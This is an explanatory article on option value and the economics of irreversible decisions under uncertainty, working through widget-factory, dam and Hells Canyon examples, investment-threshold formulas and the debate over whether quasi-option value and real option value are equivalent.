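# Option value and the economics of irreversible decisions under uncertainty

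## Why waiting can be worth something

Option value is the economic worth of keeping a choice open. It matters for irreversible decisions, such as damming a canyon or building a steel plant, when the results are uncertain and more information will become available over time. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits assumes that the decision must be made now or never. Often the decision can wait, and economists can estimate the value of being able to delay it. Environmental economists developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s to judge proposals for developing wild land, and financial economists later applied it to investment by firms.

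*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) begins with a government deciding whether to build a canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal would permanently damage the ecology of the Everglades, but if the government waits, it can still build next year. Because of this asymmetry, it should build only if the benefits exceed the construction cost and the lost recreation by some positive margin, rather than whenever they exceed them at all.

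### The basic terms

A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would cost enough to affect the choice. A sunk cost is money or effort that the spender cannot get back. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a steel plant, which can make only steel. When demand for steel falls, so does the plant's value, and selling it to another steel company recovers little. Most spending on advertising is also sunk. The cost of a car is partly sunk, because even a new car resells for well below its purchase price when buyers worry that something is wrong with it.

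The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of $50 has an expected value of $5. Discounting converts future money into today's money. At 10 percent interest, $110 a year from now is worth $100 today, because $100 in the bank would grow to $110. A project's net present value is its expected benefits minus its costs, with later amounts discounted to today. Business schools teach students to invest whenever it is positive.

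Pindyck applies the rule to an imaginary widget factory. It costs $800 to build, has no running costs and makes one widget a year forever, starting immediately. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10 percent interest, an expected $100 a year starting today is worth $1,100, so the net present value is $300 and the firm should apparently build.

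Suppose instead that the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up. Half the time it will then spend $800 on a factory worth $1,650, a gain of $850. The other half of the time it will do nothing. The expected gain is $425 next year, or $386 in today's money, which is $86 better than building now. That $86 is the real option value, the extra amount an opportunity is worth because its owner can postpone it instead of having to take it now or never.

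The $86 is the value of avoiding a possible loss minus the cost of delay. By waiting a year, the firm loses a widget worth $100 but saves about $73 by paying the $800 later, so delay costs about $27. Waiting also lets the firm avoid building the factory if the price falls to $50. The factory would then be worth only $550, which is $250 less than it costs to build, and a one-half chance of avoiding that loss next year is worth about $114 today. The difference between $114 and $27 is a dollar more than $86 because of rounding.

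The value of information is the improvement in expected payoff that a decision-maker gets from knowing more before choosing. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defines it as the best result attainable with the better information minus the best attainable with the worse, and proves that it is never negative. Someone who learns a useless fact can ignore it. Suppose a forecaster could tell the widget firm today which way the price will go. The firm would build immediately and gain $800 if the news were good, and would walk away if it were bad, so its expected gain is $400. The forecast is therefore worth $100 to a firm that must decide now or never, but only $14 to a firm that can wait, because it would learn the same thing a year later.

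A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If 100 of a factory's 1,000 pumps fail in their first year, and 90 of the surviving 900 fail in their second, the hazard rate is 10 percent in both years, even though fewer pumps fail in the second.

### When waiting has value

Waiting can be worth something only if the action is hard to undo, its results are uncertain, useful information will arrive before the later decision, and the opportunity will still be there. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis and the environment, lists uncertainty, irreversibility and learning. Pindyck requires irreversibility and the ability to invest later. The widget factory shows what happens when any one condition fails. The first row below is Pindyck's own case, and each of the other rows changes one thing.

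| Case | Build now | Wait a year | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pindyck's example | $300 | $386 | $86 |
| The firm can resell the factory next year for the full $800 | $414 | $386 | −$27 |
| The price is certain to stay at $100 | $300 | $273 | −$27 |
| The price will move, but the firm must decide before seeing it | $300 | $273 | −$27 |
| The opportunity will be gone next year | $300 | $0 | −$300 |

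In the three middle cases, waiting costs the firm $27 and gains it nothing. With a full refund, the firm can build today and hand the factory back if the price falls. With a certain price, it has no bad outcome to avoid. And if the firm will know no more next year than it knows now, waiting only postpones the same gamble. The OECD likewise says that delay gains nothing where further information cannot resolve the ignorance.

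The information must also be able to change the decision. If the price were heading for either $110 or $90, the firm would learn something by waiting a year, but it would build in both cases, since the factory is worth $990 even at a price of $90. Waiting would again have cost it $27.

The last condition may be only partly met, because the opportunity might disappear while the firm waits. Pindyck mentions a market with room for only one firm, which a competitor may enter first, and a patent or mineral lease that is about to expire. If the widget firm could lose its opportunity during the year, waiting is worth $386 multiplied by the chance that the opportunity survives. Once the risk of loss passes about 22 percent, the firm does better to build now. In McDonald and Siegel's more general model, a higher hazard rate, meaning a higher chance that the project suddenly becomes worthless, makes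 waiting less attractive, just as a higher interest rate does.

Even when all four conditions hold, waiting can lose more than it gains. If the factory cost $600 instead of $800, building now would yield $500 and waiting only $477. Pindyck finds that the two choices are worth the same when the factory costs about $642.

### Reversibility is a matter of degree

Most decisions fall between Pindyck's factory, which has no resale value, and a purchase with a full refund. The value of waiting then depends on how much it costs to reverse the decision. Suppose the firm could resell the factory next year at a loss. It would not sell for less than $550, because the factory is worth that much even if the price of its product falls. Above $550, each extra dollar of resale value makes building now less risky and so reduces the advantage of waiting, which disappears at $740. In this example, irreversibility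 justifies delay if undoing the decision would lose the firm more than $60 of its $800, but not otherwise.

Graham-Tomasi describes a more general measure from the economists Jones and Ostroy. They call one position more flexible than another if, for any given amount spent on switching, a decision-maker can reach more new positions from it. The least flexible position is one that nobody can leave, however much they spend.

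Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, show how much ordinary decisions differ in how easily they can be reversed. A manufacturer who makes too many goods this month can make fewer next month with negligible losses, but one who builds too large a plant is stuck with it for years. An oversized plant is a serious mistake for the investor but usually trivial for the economy as a whole, and Fisher and Krutilla contrast it with losses that a whole society cannot make good. Their main example is the geysers of Yellowstone National Park. Congress could repeal the law that protects the geysers and turn them over to energy production. But if power companies drew off the superheated water, underground pressure would eventually fall until the geysers stopped, and no known technique would restart them.

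Some damage is less reversible than it looks. Engineers can dismantle a dam, but sediment will have built up behind it and the reservoir's banks may have slid, so the land won't look as it did before. A clear-cut forest may grow back over centuries, perhaps without some of its animals. Fisher and Krutilla also compare a restored wilderness to a copy of a painting, which will satisfy most visitors but not a connoisseur. How reversible a loss is therefore depends partly on what people valued in the original. Fisher and Krutilla credit Burton Weisbrod with the point that there is still a case for counting the option value of preservation when restoration is possible but would take too much money or time.

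### Where the idea came from

Weisbrod argued in 1964 that people value keeping something available, such as a park, even when they are unsure whether they will ever use it. John Krutilla, an economist at Resources for the Future, took up the point in his 1967 article "Conservation Reconsidered". As Banzhaf (2016) recounts in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, Krutilla observed that preserved land can still be developed later, but developing it rules out preservation. In a shorter piece from the same year, Krutilla (1967) warned that if public agencies settle such conflicts one at a time, always in favor of the majority taste, the unique places will gradually disappear. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, also in 1974, added that the prospect of learning what a wild place is worth makes it more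 valuable to leave it alone for now. McDonald and Siegel, who cited both Krutilla and Henry, treated investment as an option and calculated the best time to exercise it. In the version of their paper published in 1986, they reported that, under reasonable assumptions, it is best to wait until benefits are twice the investment cost. Dixit and Pindyck gave the first detailed account of the approach in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

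### The older meaning of "option value"

Economists who followed Weisbrod gave his term "option value" a different meaning, and the two meanings are still confused. In this older sense, option value is a premium for risk, which arises because people dislike risk. It equals the option price minus the expected consumer's surplus. The option price is the most that a person would pay today, before knowing how things will turn out, to keep a good available. The expected consumer's surplus is the probability-weighted average of what the good will be worth to that person beyond what they pay to use it.

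Cicchetti and Freeman concluded in 1971 that this premium is never negative, which would have made it a dependable argument for preservation. Schmalensee concluded a year later that it can be positive or negative. Anderson (1980) tried to reconcile the two results in *A note on option value and the expected value of consumer's surplus*.

A small calculation shows how option value can be positive or negative. Suppose a person will have either $400 or $1,000 to spend next month, with equal probability, and their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of money. A nearby park will be worth $200 to them in one of the two cases and nothing in the other, so the expected surplus is $100. If the park is valuable when money is short, because it replaces a holiday, the person would pay about $137 today to keep it. The option value is the $37 difference between that payment and the expected surplus. If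 the park is valuable only when money is plentiful, because getting there is expensive, the person would pay about $52, and the option value is −$48. The park reduces the person's risk in the first case, as insurance would, and increases it in the second. Fisher and Krutilla note that option value can also be negative because preservation carries risks of its own, such as floods or power failures that a dam would have prevented. According to the OECD's chapter, leaving this premium out of cost-benefit studies causes no major error in practice.

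The value of waiting to learn does not depend on a dislike of risk. In Pindyck's example, investors can diversify away the risk in widget prices. The firm could also remove the risk from building today by selling widgets in advance on a futures market, but the factory would still have a net present value of $300, against $386 for waiting. Environmental economists call their version quasi-option value, which is the value of the information expected to arrive, provided the decision-maker does not take the irreversible action now. It is closely related to the real option value of the investment literature, but the OECD cites a formal proof by Traeger that the two are distinct.

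## Quasi-option value: what it is worth to leave a place undeveloped

Arrow and Fisher imagined a planner who decides twice whether to develop a piece of wild land, once now and once in the future. Before the second decision, the planner learns what the land is worth in its natural state. Development is permanent, so this knowledge is useful only if the land is still wild. Claude Henry published a similar model in the same year. His term "irreversibility effect" now refers to the claim that expecting to learn more is a reason to do less of what cannot be undone.

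Suppose a utility wants to dam a valley. The dam would yield $10 million in the first period and $80 million in the second. The untouched valley would yield nothing in the first period and either nothing or $140 million in the second, with equal probability. Perhaps biologists are studying a plant that grows only there, which will prove either medically useless or very valuable. The example omits discounting to keep the arithmetic simple.

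Building now yields 90. If the planner waits but learns nothing, the dam is worth 80 in the second period and the valley is worth 70 on average, so the planner builds the dam and ends up 10 worse off than if it had built immediately. If the biologists finish in time, the planner can keep the valley if the plant is valuable and build the dam if it is useless.

| Decision today | Plant is useless | Plant is valuable | Average |
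|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 80 (build) | 140 (keep the valley) | 110 |

Quasi-option value is the difference between the last two averages, which is 30. It reverses the decision, because a planner who ignores the biologists compares 90 with 80 and builds, while one who takes them into account compares 90 with 110 and waits. The 30 is also the expected value of a one-half chance of avoiding a loss of 60, since a valuable valley is worth 60 more than the dam that would have replaced it.

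### The general result

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the model in Hanemann's notation. The amounts of land developed in the first and second periods are d₁ and d₂. Each is either 0 (none of the land) or 1 (all of it), and their sum cannot exceed 1. First-period benefits are B₁(d₁). Second-period benefits are B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), where θ is whatever the planner does not yet know. E is the expected value, and max is the larger of two amounts.

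If the planner develops now, the land will be developed in the second period whatever θ turns out to be. Learning makes no difference, and the total is

V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

If the planner waits and learns nothing, the second decision has to rest on averages:

V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

If the planner waits and learns θ, the second decision can be the right one in every case:

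V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

Quasi-option value is V̂(0) − V∗(0). The first-period benefits cancel, which leaves

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

An uninformed planner chooses the option with the larger average benefit, while an informed planner learns θ first and chooses the option with the larger benefit in each case. By Jensen's inequality, the informed planner's average benefit is never lower. Whatever θ is, the informed planner's choice is at least as good as developing, so its average benefit is at least the average from developing. The same is true of preserving, so its average benefit is at least the larger of the two averages.

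Quasi-option value is zero when the same choice is best for every θ. If the valley could be worth only 60 or 80, the dam would never be the worse choice, so learning would change nothing. Quasi-option value would be 15 if the valley could be worth 30 or 110, and 30 if it could be worth 0 or 140. The valley's average value is 70 in all three cases, so the increase comes entirely from greater uncertainty.

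When the dam has the higher expected benefit in the second period, as it does here, the planner should build now only if the dam's first-period advantage is larger than the quasi-option value. The dam would have to yield more than 30 in the first period, instead of 10. Fisher (1997) argues in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that quasi-option value is formally equivalent to real option value, and concedes that it may seem irrational to replace uncertain benefits with their expected values. Generations of cost-benefit analysts, including Fisher, did so anyway.

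The model assumes that the planner learns just as much whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann defend this assumption for wild species, because people discover their medical uses through research and not by clearing their habitat. Economists have since built other models in which the prospect of learning favors less caution.

None of this requires the planner to dislike risk, because the 110 in the example is an ordinary average. A strong dislike of risk would favor building the dam now, which yields a certain 90, over waiting, which yields 80 or 140. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the benefits can be measured in satisfaction instead of money, in which case the same algebra covers planners who do dislike risk.

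### A value with a condition attached

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value differs from the value of information. In the valley example, an uninformed planner would build at once and get 90, while an informed one would wait and get 110, so the information is worth 20. Quasi-option value is 30 because it compares two planners who both leave the valley undeveloped. The informed planner gets 110 and the uninformed one gets 80, so waiting is a mistake for the uninformed planner, who would have got 90 by building.

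The difference matters if the biologists need money to finish their study, because the planner should pay them up to 20 but not 30. If the dam instead yielded 40 in the first period, building now would be worth 120, more than the 110 from waiting, and even a planner who expected to learn would build. The information would then be worth nothing, but quasi-option value would still be 30. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann prove that quasi-option value is never smaller than the value of information in the whole decision.

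### Developing land by degrees

Most land can be developed a piece at a time. Suppose a reservoir can flood any part of a 100-square-mile valley. In the first period, flooding the first square mile brings a net benefit of about $60,000, and each further square mile brings $1,000 less, so the benefit of flooding another square mile falls to zero at 60 square miles. In the second period, the first square mile will be worth either $90,000 or $30,000, with equal probability, and the benefit will decline in the same way. A planner who expects to learn nothing floods 60 square miles.

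A planner who expects to learn which figure is right should stop flooding at 50 square miles. The fiftieth square mile brings $10,000 in the first period. If the higher figure is right, the planner will want it flooded in the second period anyway, so flooding it early does no harm. If the lower figure is right, it will lose $20,000 in the second period, because the planner can't drain it. The chance of that is one-half, so the expected loss is $10,000, which equals the first-period gain.

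In this case, quasi-option value depends on how much land the planner has already flooded. The information is worth $450,000 if none has been flooded, $350,000 at 50 square miles, and nothing at 90. These figures don't show where to stop, but a charge of $10,000 per square mile would lead a planner who ignored learning to stop at 50, the same point as a planner who took it into account.

Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, proposed calling the charge a "quasi-option tax" and keeping "quasi-option value" for the change in total benefits. Krutilla and Fisher had defined quasi-option value as such a tax in a 1975 book. When the choice is all or nothing, the tax and the value can be equal, as in the dam example, which helps explain why economists confused them. Graham-Tomasi also proved that, with diminishing returns of the kind in this example,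 a planner who expects to learn develops less land at first, provided that some possible discovery would make the planner want to undo part of the development. Hanemann warned that some conclusions from the all-or-nothing model need modifying when partial development is possible.

### Hells Canyon

The best-known application is to Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America, on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon. In the 1950s the dispute was over who should dam it. As Ewert (2001) recounts, Senator Wayne Morse and Representative Gracie Pfost wanted a federal dam almost as high as Hoover Dam. The Idaho Power Company won the license and built three smaller ones. Krutilla and Otto Eckstein compared the rival plans in a 1958 book, in which, according to Banzhaf, they treated wilderness preservation as outside economics.

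Idaho Power's dams are an example of learning too late. According to a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the company began building the first dam, Brownlee, in 1956, the same year that regulators authorized studies of how to get salmon past it. The company hung a plastic net 120 feet deep across the reservoir to guide young fish to collection points, from which trucks would take them downstream. Many fish went under the net or through it. By the time it was clear in 1962 that the net would never work, two of the dams were standing. In 1963 the regulators ordered the company to abandon the net and buy land for a hatchery.

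Meanwhile four private utilities had applied to build another dam farther downstream, at a site called High Mountain Sheep. It would have been 670 feet tall, with a reservoir 58 miles long. The Federal Power Commission licensed it in 1964, but the Interior Department sued, partly to protect salmon. In 1967 the Supreme Court told the commission to reconsider, including whether any dam was in the public interest. Krutilla testified when the commission reopened the case.

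*The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) analyzes the value of a dam, whose benefit is the money it saves compared with the next cheapest source of electricity. Analysts usually assumed the cost of the alternative would never change, although new power plants had been getting cheaper for decades. Allowing for this progress reduced the dam's gross benefits by only 5 to 11 percent but cut its net benefits roughly in half, because the dam had been only slightly cheaper than the alternative. At a discount rate of 9 percent and technical progress of 4 percent a year, the dam was worth $13.8 million.

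Fisher and colleagues could not put a price on everything the canyon offered, so they calculated how much it would have to be worth in the first year to match the dam. Because demand for wilderness recreation was growing and nobody could build another canyon, they assumed that the number of visits would grow by 10 percent a year at first and the value of a visit by 5 percent. On those assumptions, the canyon needed to be worth only $80,122 in the first year. They estimated that it was worth $895,000, including $420,000 for fishing, $185,000 for the hunting that would be lost and $290,000 for damage to the rest of the hunting in the area. The required value stayed below $150,000 in every variation they tabulated, and they concluded that the canyon should stay as it was.

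That conclusion depends heavily on the yearly benefits growing. A constant $895,000 a year forever is worth only $9.9 million at a 9 percent discount rate, which is less than the dam is worth. Fisher and colleagues did not test this case, since the slowest growth in visits they tabulated was an initial 7.5 percent a year. But the $895,000 left out whatever they could not price, including the canyon's rare ecology.

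It also left out quasi-option value. *Mining and Quasi-Option Value* (Costello and Kolstad, 2015) traces the concept partly to a proposed dam on the Snake River, where cost-benefit analysis favored building and the permanent loss of the river seemed to make no difference. But the 1972 study used expected values throughout and did not allow for learning. *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon* (Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) listed option value among the losses it had not evaluated. Its case against the dam was that building would be irreversible and that the dam's benefits would predictably shrink while the canyon's grew, so a dam that looked worthwhile at first could become one that people wished they could remove. Fisher and colleagues showed that under those conditions a planner should build immediately or not at all. Including quasi-option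 value could only have strengthened the case for preservation.

The economists did not persuade the commission, which eventually granted the license, according to *High Mountain Sheep Dam* (Marcus, 1975), a Harvard teaching case. Congress then passed *Public Law 94-199* (1975), which created the Hells Canyon National Recreation Area, barred the commission from licensing new dams there and canceled another dam planned downstream. Idaho Power's existing dams stayed. A later Congress could repeal the law and allow a dam, so the country still has the option it would have lost by building one.

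### Trying to measure it

In the 1970s, a search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, turned up a wild relative of corn that grows back every year without replanting. The plant would have been lost if someone had already cleared the site for farming. Fisher and Hanemann tried to calculate how many dollars it would have been worth, just before the discovery, to keep the site undeveloped.

The calculation used a simplified version of published supply and demand curves for American corn, with a one-in-four chance that preserving the site would bring any benefit. In the best case, a new kind of corn would lower the price at which farmers start to supply corn from $1.97 a bushel to $1.25, which would be worth $6.82 billion a year. Developing the site was assumed to be worth up to $7 billion, with a 90 percent chance of some gain. The expected future benefit was $3.111 billion from development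 and $0.763 billion from preservation. Quasi-option value came to $0.328 billion. Even though development looked four times as valuable, the planner should have waited unless developing immediately brought at least that much more in current benefits than preservation did.

Only the corn market figures in this calculation come from data. Fisher and Hanemann chose the probabilities and the remarkably high value for developing a remote mountainside, and they describe the example as partly hypothetical. A real study would have to survey the site, list its plants and animals, and estimate the chances that any of them would prove useful. Quasi-option value is hard to measure mainly because the analyst needs probabilities for discoveries that nobody has made and a forecast of how much researchers will have learned by the time of the next decision.

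Fisher and Hanemann also suggested a survey asking planners directly how much they would pay for information about the land's future benefits, assuming that they do not develop it now. Fisher and Hanemann admit that this is a complicated question. The answer might also depend on whether the survey asks for that payment or for the compensation planners would want for going without the information.

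Sometimes the planner only needs to know that quasi-option value is positive, not how large it is. Costello and Kolstad show this for mines, motivated by the proposed Pebble gold mine near an important Alaskan salmon fishery. In a standard model of exhaustible resources, the price of ore minus the cost of extracting it rises at the rate of interest. The owner of a mine with typical costs then earns the same, in today's money, by digging now or later. If the environmental damage is uncertain and the owner will learn more about it, even a small quasi-option value is enough to justify waiting. But each year that a dam is delayed loses the electricity it would have generated, so the planner has to know whether the information is worth more than that electricity.

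## Real options: when to pay a cost that cannot be recovered

Dixit and Pindyck's book uses the widget factory example from Pindyck's article, doubling every dollar amount but keeping the same odds and interest rate. The factory costs $1,600, and a widget sells for $200 now and for either $300 or $100 from next year on. Building now is worth $600 and waiting a year is worth $773, so the real option value is $173.

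The firm holds a real option, the right but not the obligation to take a costly action later. It resembles a call option on a share, which lets its owner buy the share at a fixed price. Building uses up the option, so the firm gives up the option's $773 value on top of the $1,600 it pays. Building now therefore costs $2,373 in total, more than the $2,200 the factory is worth. On Pindyck's figures, the firm should build now only if the price has more than an 88 percent chance of rising.

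The method traders use to value options on shares also gives $773. Suppose the firm borrows 8.5 widgets, sells them for $1,700 and puts the money in the bank. Next year it will have $1,870, but it must pay the lender a fee of $170 and buy 8.5 widgets to give back. If the price has risen, those widgets cost $2,550, but the option to build is worth $1,700. If the price has fallen, the widgets cost $850 and the option is worthless. The firm ends up with $850 in both cases. Since the option lets the firm secure $850 next year without risk, it must be worth $850 discounted by a year, which is $773.

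### A rule for projects whose value keeps changing

The owner of the widget factory learns everything in one year. McDonald and Siegel solved a harder problem, in which the uncertainty never ends. A project costs a fixed amount I, and its benefits would have a present value of V if the investor built it today. The investor knows the current V, but V changes at random, and past changes don't help predict future ones. The investor can wait indefinitely. The best policy is to invest the first time V reaches a certain threshold.

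A higher threshold means a larger profit, but the investor will probably wait longer for it and may never get it. McDonald and Siegel show that a dollar to be received when the project's value first climbs from V to C is worth (V/C)^β today, where β is a number greater than 1 that depends on interest rates and on how V behaves. A policy of investing at C is therefore worth

(C − I) × (V/C)^β.

Suppose that a project costs $100 million, is currently worth exactly that, and has a β of 2. Investing when its value reaches $150 million brings a profit of $50 million, which is worth $22 million today. A threshold of $200 million is worth $25 million today, and one of $300 million is worth $22 million again. The best threshold is always

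V* = β/(β − 1) × I,

which is twice the cost when β is 2. The formula for β is

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²).

Here r is the interest rate on a safe investment. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in V. For comparison, McDonald and Siegel put the volatility of the stock market at 20 percent.

The payout rate, δ, is the share of the project's value that its owner receives each year in cash. An investor who waits misses this income, just as the holder of a call option misses the dividends on the share. In Pindyck's example of an apartment building, δ is the rent as a share of the building's value. If δ were zero, waiting would cost nothing and nobody would invest. If it were very large, the threshold would fall almost to the project's cost, and the ordinary net present value rule would be nearly right. More generally, δ is the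 return investors demand from the project minus the rate at which they expect V to grow.

If the interest and payout rates are both 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent, σ² is also 0.04 and β is 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2), or 2, so the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At a volatility of 40 percent, β is about 1.37 and the threshold is about 3.7 times the cost. The table gives this multiple for other cases, all with an interest rate of 4 percent.

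| Volatility | Payout rate of 4 percent | Payout rate of 8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 20 percent | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 30 percent | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 40 percent | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The effect of a higher interest rate depends on what else changes with it. Suppose the rate rises from 4 to 8 percent while volatility stays at 20 percent. Pindyck keeps the payout rate fixed, and the threshold rises from 2 to 2.8 times the cost because a higher rate reduces the present value of a cost paid later. McDonald and Siegel keep the project's expected growth fixed, so the payout rate also rises to 8 percent and the threshold falls to 1.6 times the cost. In their model, a hazard rate of 4 percent a year lowers the threshold by the same amount.

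Waiting can make sense even for a project that is losing value. McDonald and Siegel find that if investors expect the project's value to fall by a quarter over the next year, it can still be best to wait to invest until that value exceeds the cost by as much as 20 percent.

### Why uncertainty raises the threshold

A more volatile project is more likely to become either very valuable or nearly worthless. The investor gains from the first possibility and can avoid the second by not building. In the formula, a dollar received when the project's value doubles is worth 25 cents today at 20 percent volatility and 39 cents at 40 percent. Holding out for a larger profit therefore costs less when volatility is high.

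Uncertainty can make an opportunity more valuable while making its owner less willing to use it. Pindyck suggests that this is why, when oil prices fell and became harder to predict in the mid-1980s, oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave a rule for when to stop waiting. An investor should go ahead only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment will be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. For the widget factory, a year's delay costs $55, while a one-half chance of avoiding a $500 mistake next year is worth $227 today, so the firm should wait.

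Under this rule, only the possible bad outcomes affect whether to wait. This is called the "bad news principle." If the higher of the two possible prices were $400 instead of $300, building now would be worth $1,100 and waiting $1,273. Both values rise by $500 because the firm will own a factory in the good case whether it builds now or later, so the advantage of waiting is still $173. If instead the lower price were $50, building now would be worth $350, while waiting would still be worth $773. The advantage of waiting would grow to $423.

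In a 1983 paper, Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, tried to explain why investment collapses in recessions. One of his examples is an energy cartel that may or may not last. In a simplified version, an energy-intensive machine earns $100 a year without the cartel and $60 with it, while an energy-saving machine earns $80 in either case. There is a 50% chance that the cartel is permanent, and firms will find out next year. A dollar next year is worth 90 cents now. Bought today, the energy-saving machine is worth $800 and the energy-intensive one $780, but waiting a year to choose is worth $810. Firms therefore buy neither, even though both would earn money immediately and idle funds earn nothing. In Bernanke's full model, they later invest all at once when the cartel looks likely to survive. Firms do not pause like this when nobody expects the uncertainty to be resolved soon.

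McDonald and Siegel found an exception to the rule that uncertainty raises the threshold. If a project tends to do badly when the rest of the economy does, investors demand a higher return as it becomes more volatile. Suppose they demand a return 8 percentage points higher when volatility rises from 20 to 40 percent, and the project's expected growth does not change. The payout rate then rises from 4 to 12 percent, and the threshold falls from 2 to 1.8 times the cost.

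### Options to sell, expand and stop

The threshold formula assumes that the investor can never sell the project and can always build it later at the same cost. Abel, Dixit and colleagues drop both assumptions in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (1995). A firm that builds now gives up a call option, the choice of building later. If it can resell what it builds, it gains a put option, the right to sell at a set price. The firm should subtract the value of the call from the net present value and add the value of the put.

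The widget factory's net present value is $600, and the call, the option to build next year instead, is worth $773. The firm should therefore build now if the put, the option to resell the factory, is worth more than $173, which requires a resale price above $1,480. Even if the factory has no resale value, the firm should build now if construction will cost more than $1,980 next year, because the call is then worth less than $600. Abel and colleagues note that scarce land and permits, among other obstacles, may make it harder to build later. A firm that can sell but cannot expand later should invest more than the simple net present value rule recommends.

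Greater uncertainty makes both options more valuable, so it can either raise or lower investment overall. The option to resell also changes the bad news principle. If the firm could resell the factory for $1,300, it would sell at a widget price of $100, when the factory is worth $1,100, and also at a price of $50. It would receive $1,300 in both cases, so how bad the news was would not matter. Abel and colleagues call the general result a "Goldilocks principle", in which the exact news matters only when it is neither good enough to make the firm expand nor bad enough to make it sell.

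Firms can also build some projects in stages and stop partway, so paying for the first stage buys an option on the rest. Suppose a firm must start a factory this year or lose the opportunity. The first stage costs $400 now and the second costs $1,870 next year, after which the factory makes one widget a year at the same uncertain price as before. A firm that commits to both stages now will lose $100 on average. A firm that can check the price before the second stage will finish the factory only if the price has gone up, and it will gain $250 on average.

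### How real option value differs from quasi-option value

Economists have argued over Fisher's claim that quasi-option value is equivalent to real option value. Both values seemed to compare a choice made after learning with a choice based on averages, and Fisher hoped the equivalence would let environmental economists use results from the much larger literature on investment. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate, 2005) showed that Fisher's proof was flawed.

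The widget factory shows how quasi-option value and real option value differ. If the firm waits a year but learns nothing, it will still build, and the project is worth $545. If it learns while waiting, the project is worth $773. Quasi-option value is what learning adds for a firm that waits, so it is $773 minus $545, or about $227 before rounding. Real option value compares waiting with the firm's best choice if it had to decide now or never. That choice is to build and gain $600, so real option value is $173. The two values differ by the $55 that the firm loses through delay alone. Mensink and Requate therefore split real option value into quasi-option value and a "postponement value", which is −$55 here. In the earlier dam example, quasi-option value was 30 and delay alone reduced the value by 10, so real option value is 20.

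In Fisher's proof, the payoff from waiting cancels out, which is valid only if a firm that expected to learn nothing would also wait. Such a firm would build this factory at once, so the proof fails here. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, point out that the two values can coincide when a decision-maker who expected to learn nothing would also wait. Fisher conceded the error in 2005, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

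Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives a relation that covers every case:

real option value = quasi-option value + simple option value − max{NPV, 0} − min{V̂(0) − V(1), 0}.

NPV is the net present value of building now. The simple option value is what the ability to build later would be worth, compared with never building, if the firm learned nothing in the meantime. As in the previous section, V̂(0) is the value of waiting and learning, and V(1) is the value of acting now. The last term matters only when acting now is better, when it keeps real option value at zero because a firm with the right to wait does not have to use it. For the factory, the formula gives 227 + 545 − 600 − 0, which is 173 when calculated from the unrounded terms.

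The next table applies the formula to factories with different costs.

| Cost of the factory | Build now | Wait without learning | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Real option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | $1,000 | $909 | $955 | $45 | $0 |
| $1,600 | $600 | $545 | $773 | $227 | $173 |
| $2,400 | −$200 | $0 (never build) | $409 | $409 | $409 |

The cheapest factory has a positive quasi-option value, but the firm should still build it now. If the factory costs $2,400, a firm that expected to learn nothing would never build, so it loses nothing by delaying, and quasi-option value equals real option value. Real option value can be larger if a project would lose money now but is likely to be profitable later.

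*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* also expresses quasi-option value in financial terms, as the smaller of the values of a call and a put. The call, worth $773, is the right to build next year, and it measures the gain from news to a firm that would not build without it. The put, worth $227, is the right to avoid owning a factory that is worth less than it cost, and it measures the gain from news to a firm that would otherwise build.

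The same paper recommends using real option value for decisions, since quasi-option value leaves out the income that a firm loses by waiting. Traeger agrees that real option value gives the simpler rule, which is to wait if it is positive and follow the net present value if it is zero. Someone using quasi-option value must first add the simple option value, then compare the total with the net present value. But Traeger sees a use for this longer method because it separates the gain from learning from the cost of delay. For a public decision about a dam or a forest, that breakdown may be worth the extra step, since people can disagree about only one of the two.

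### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

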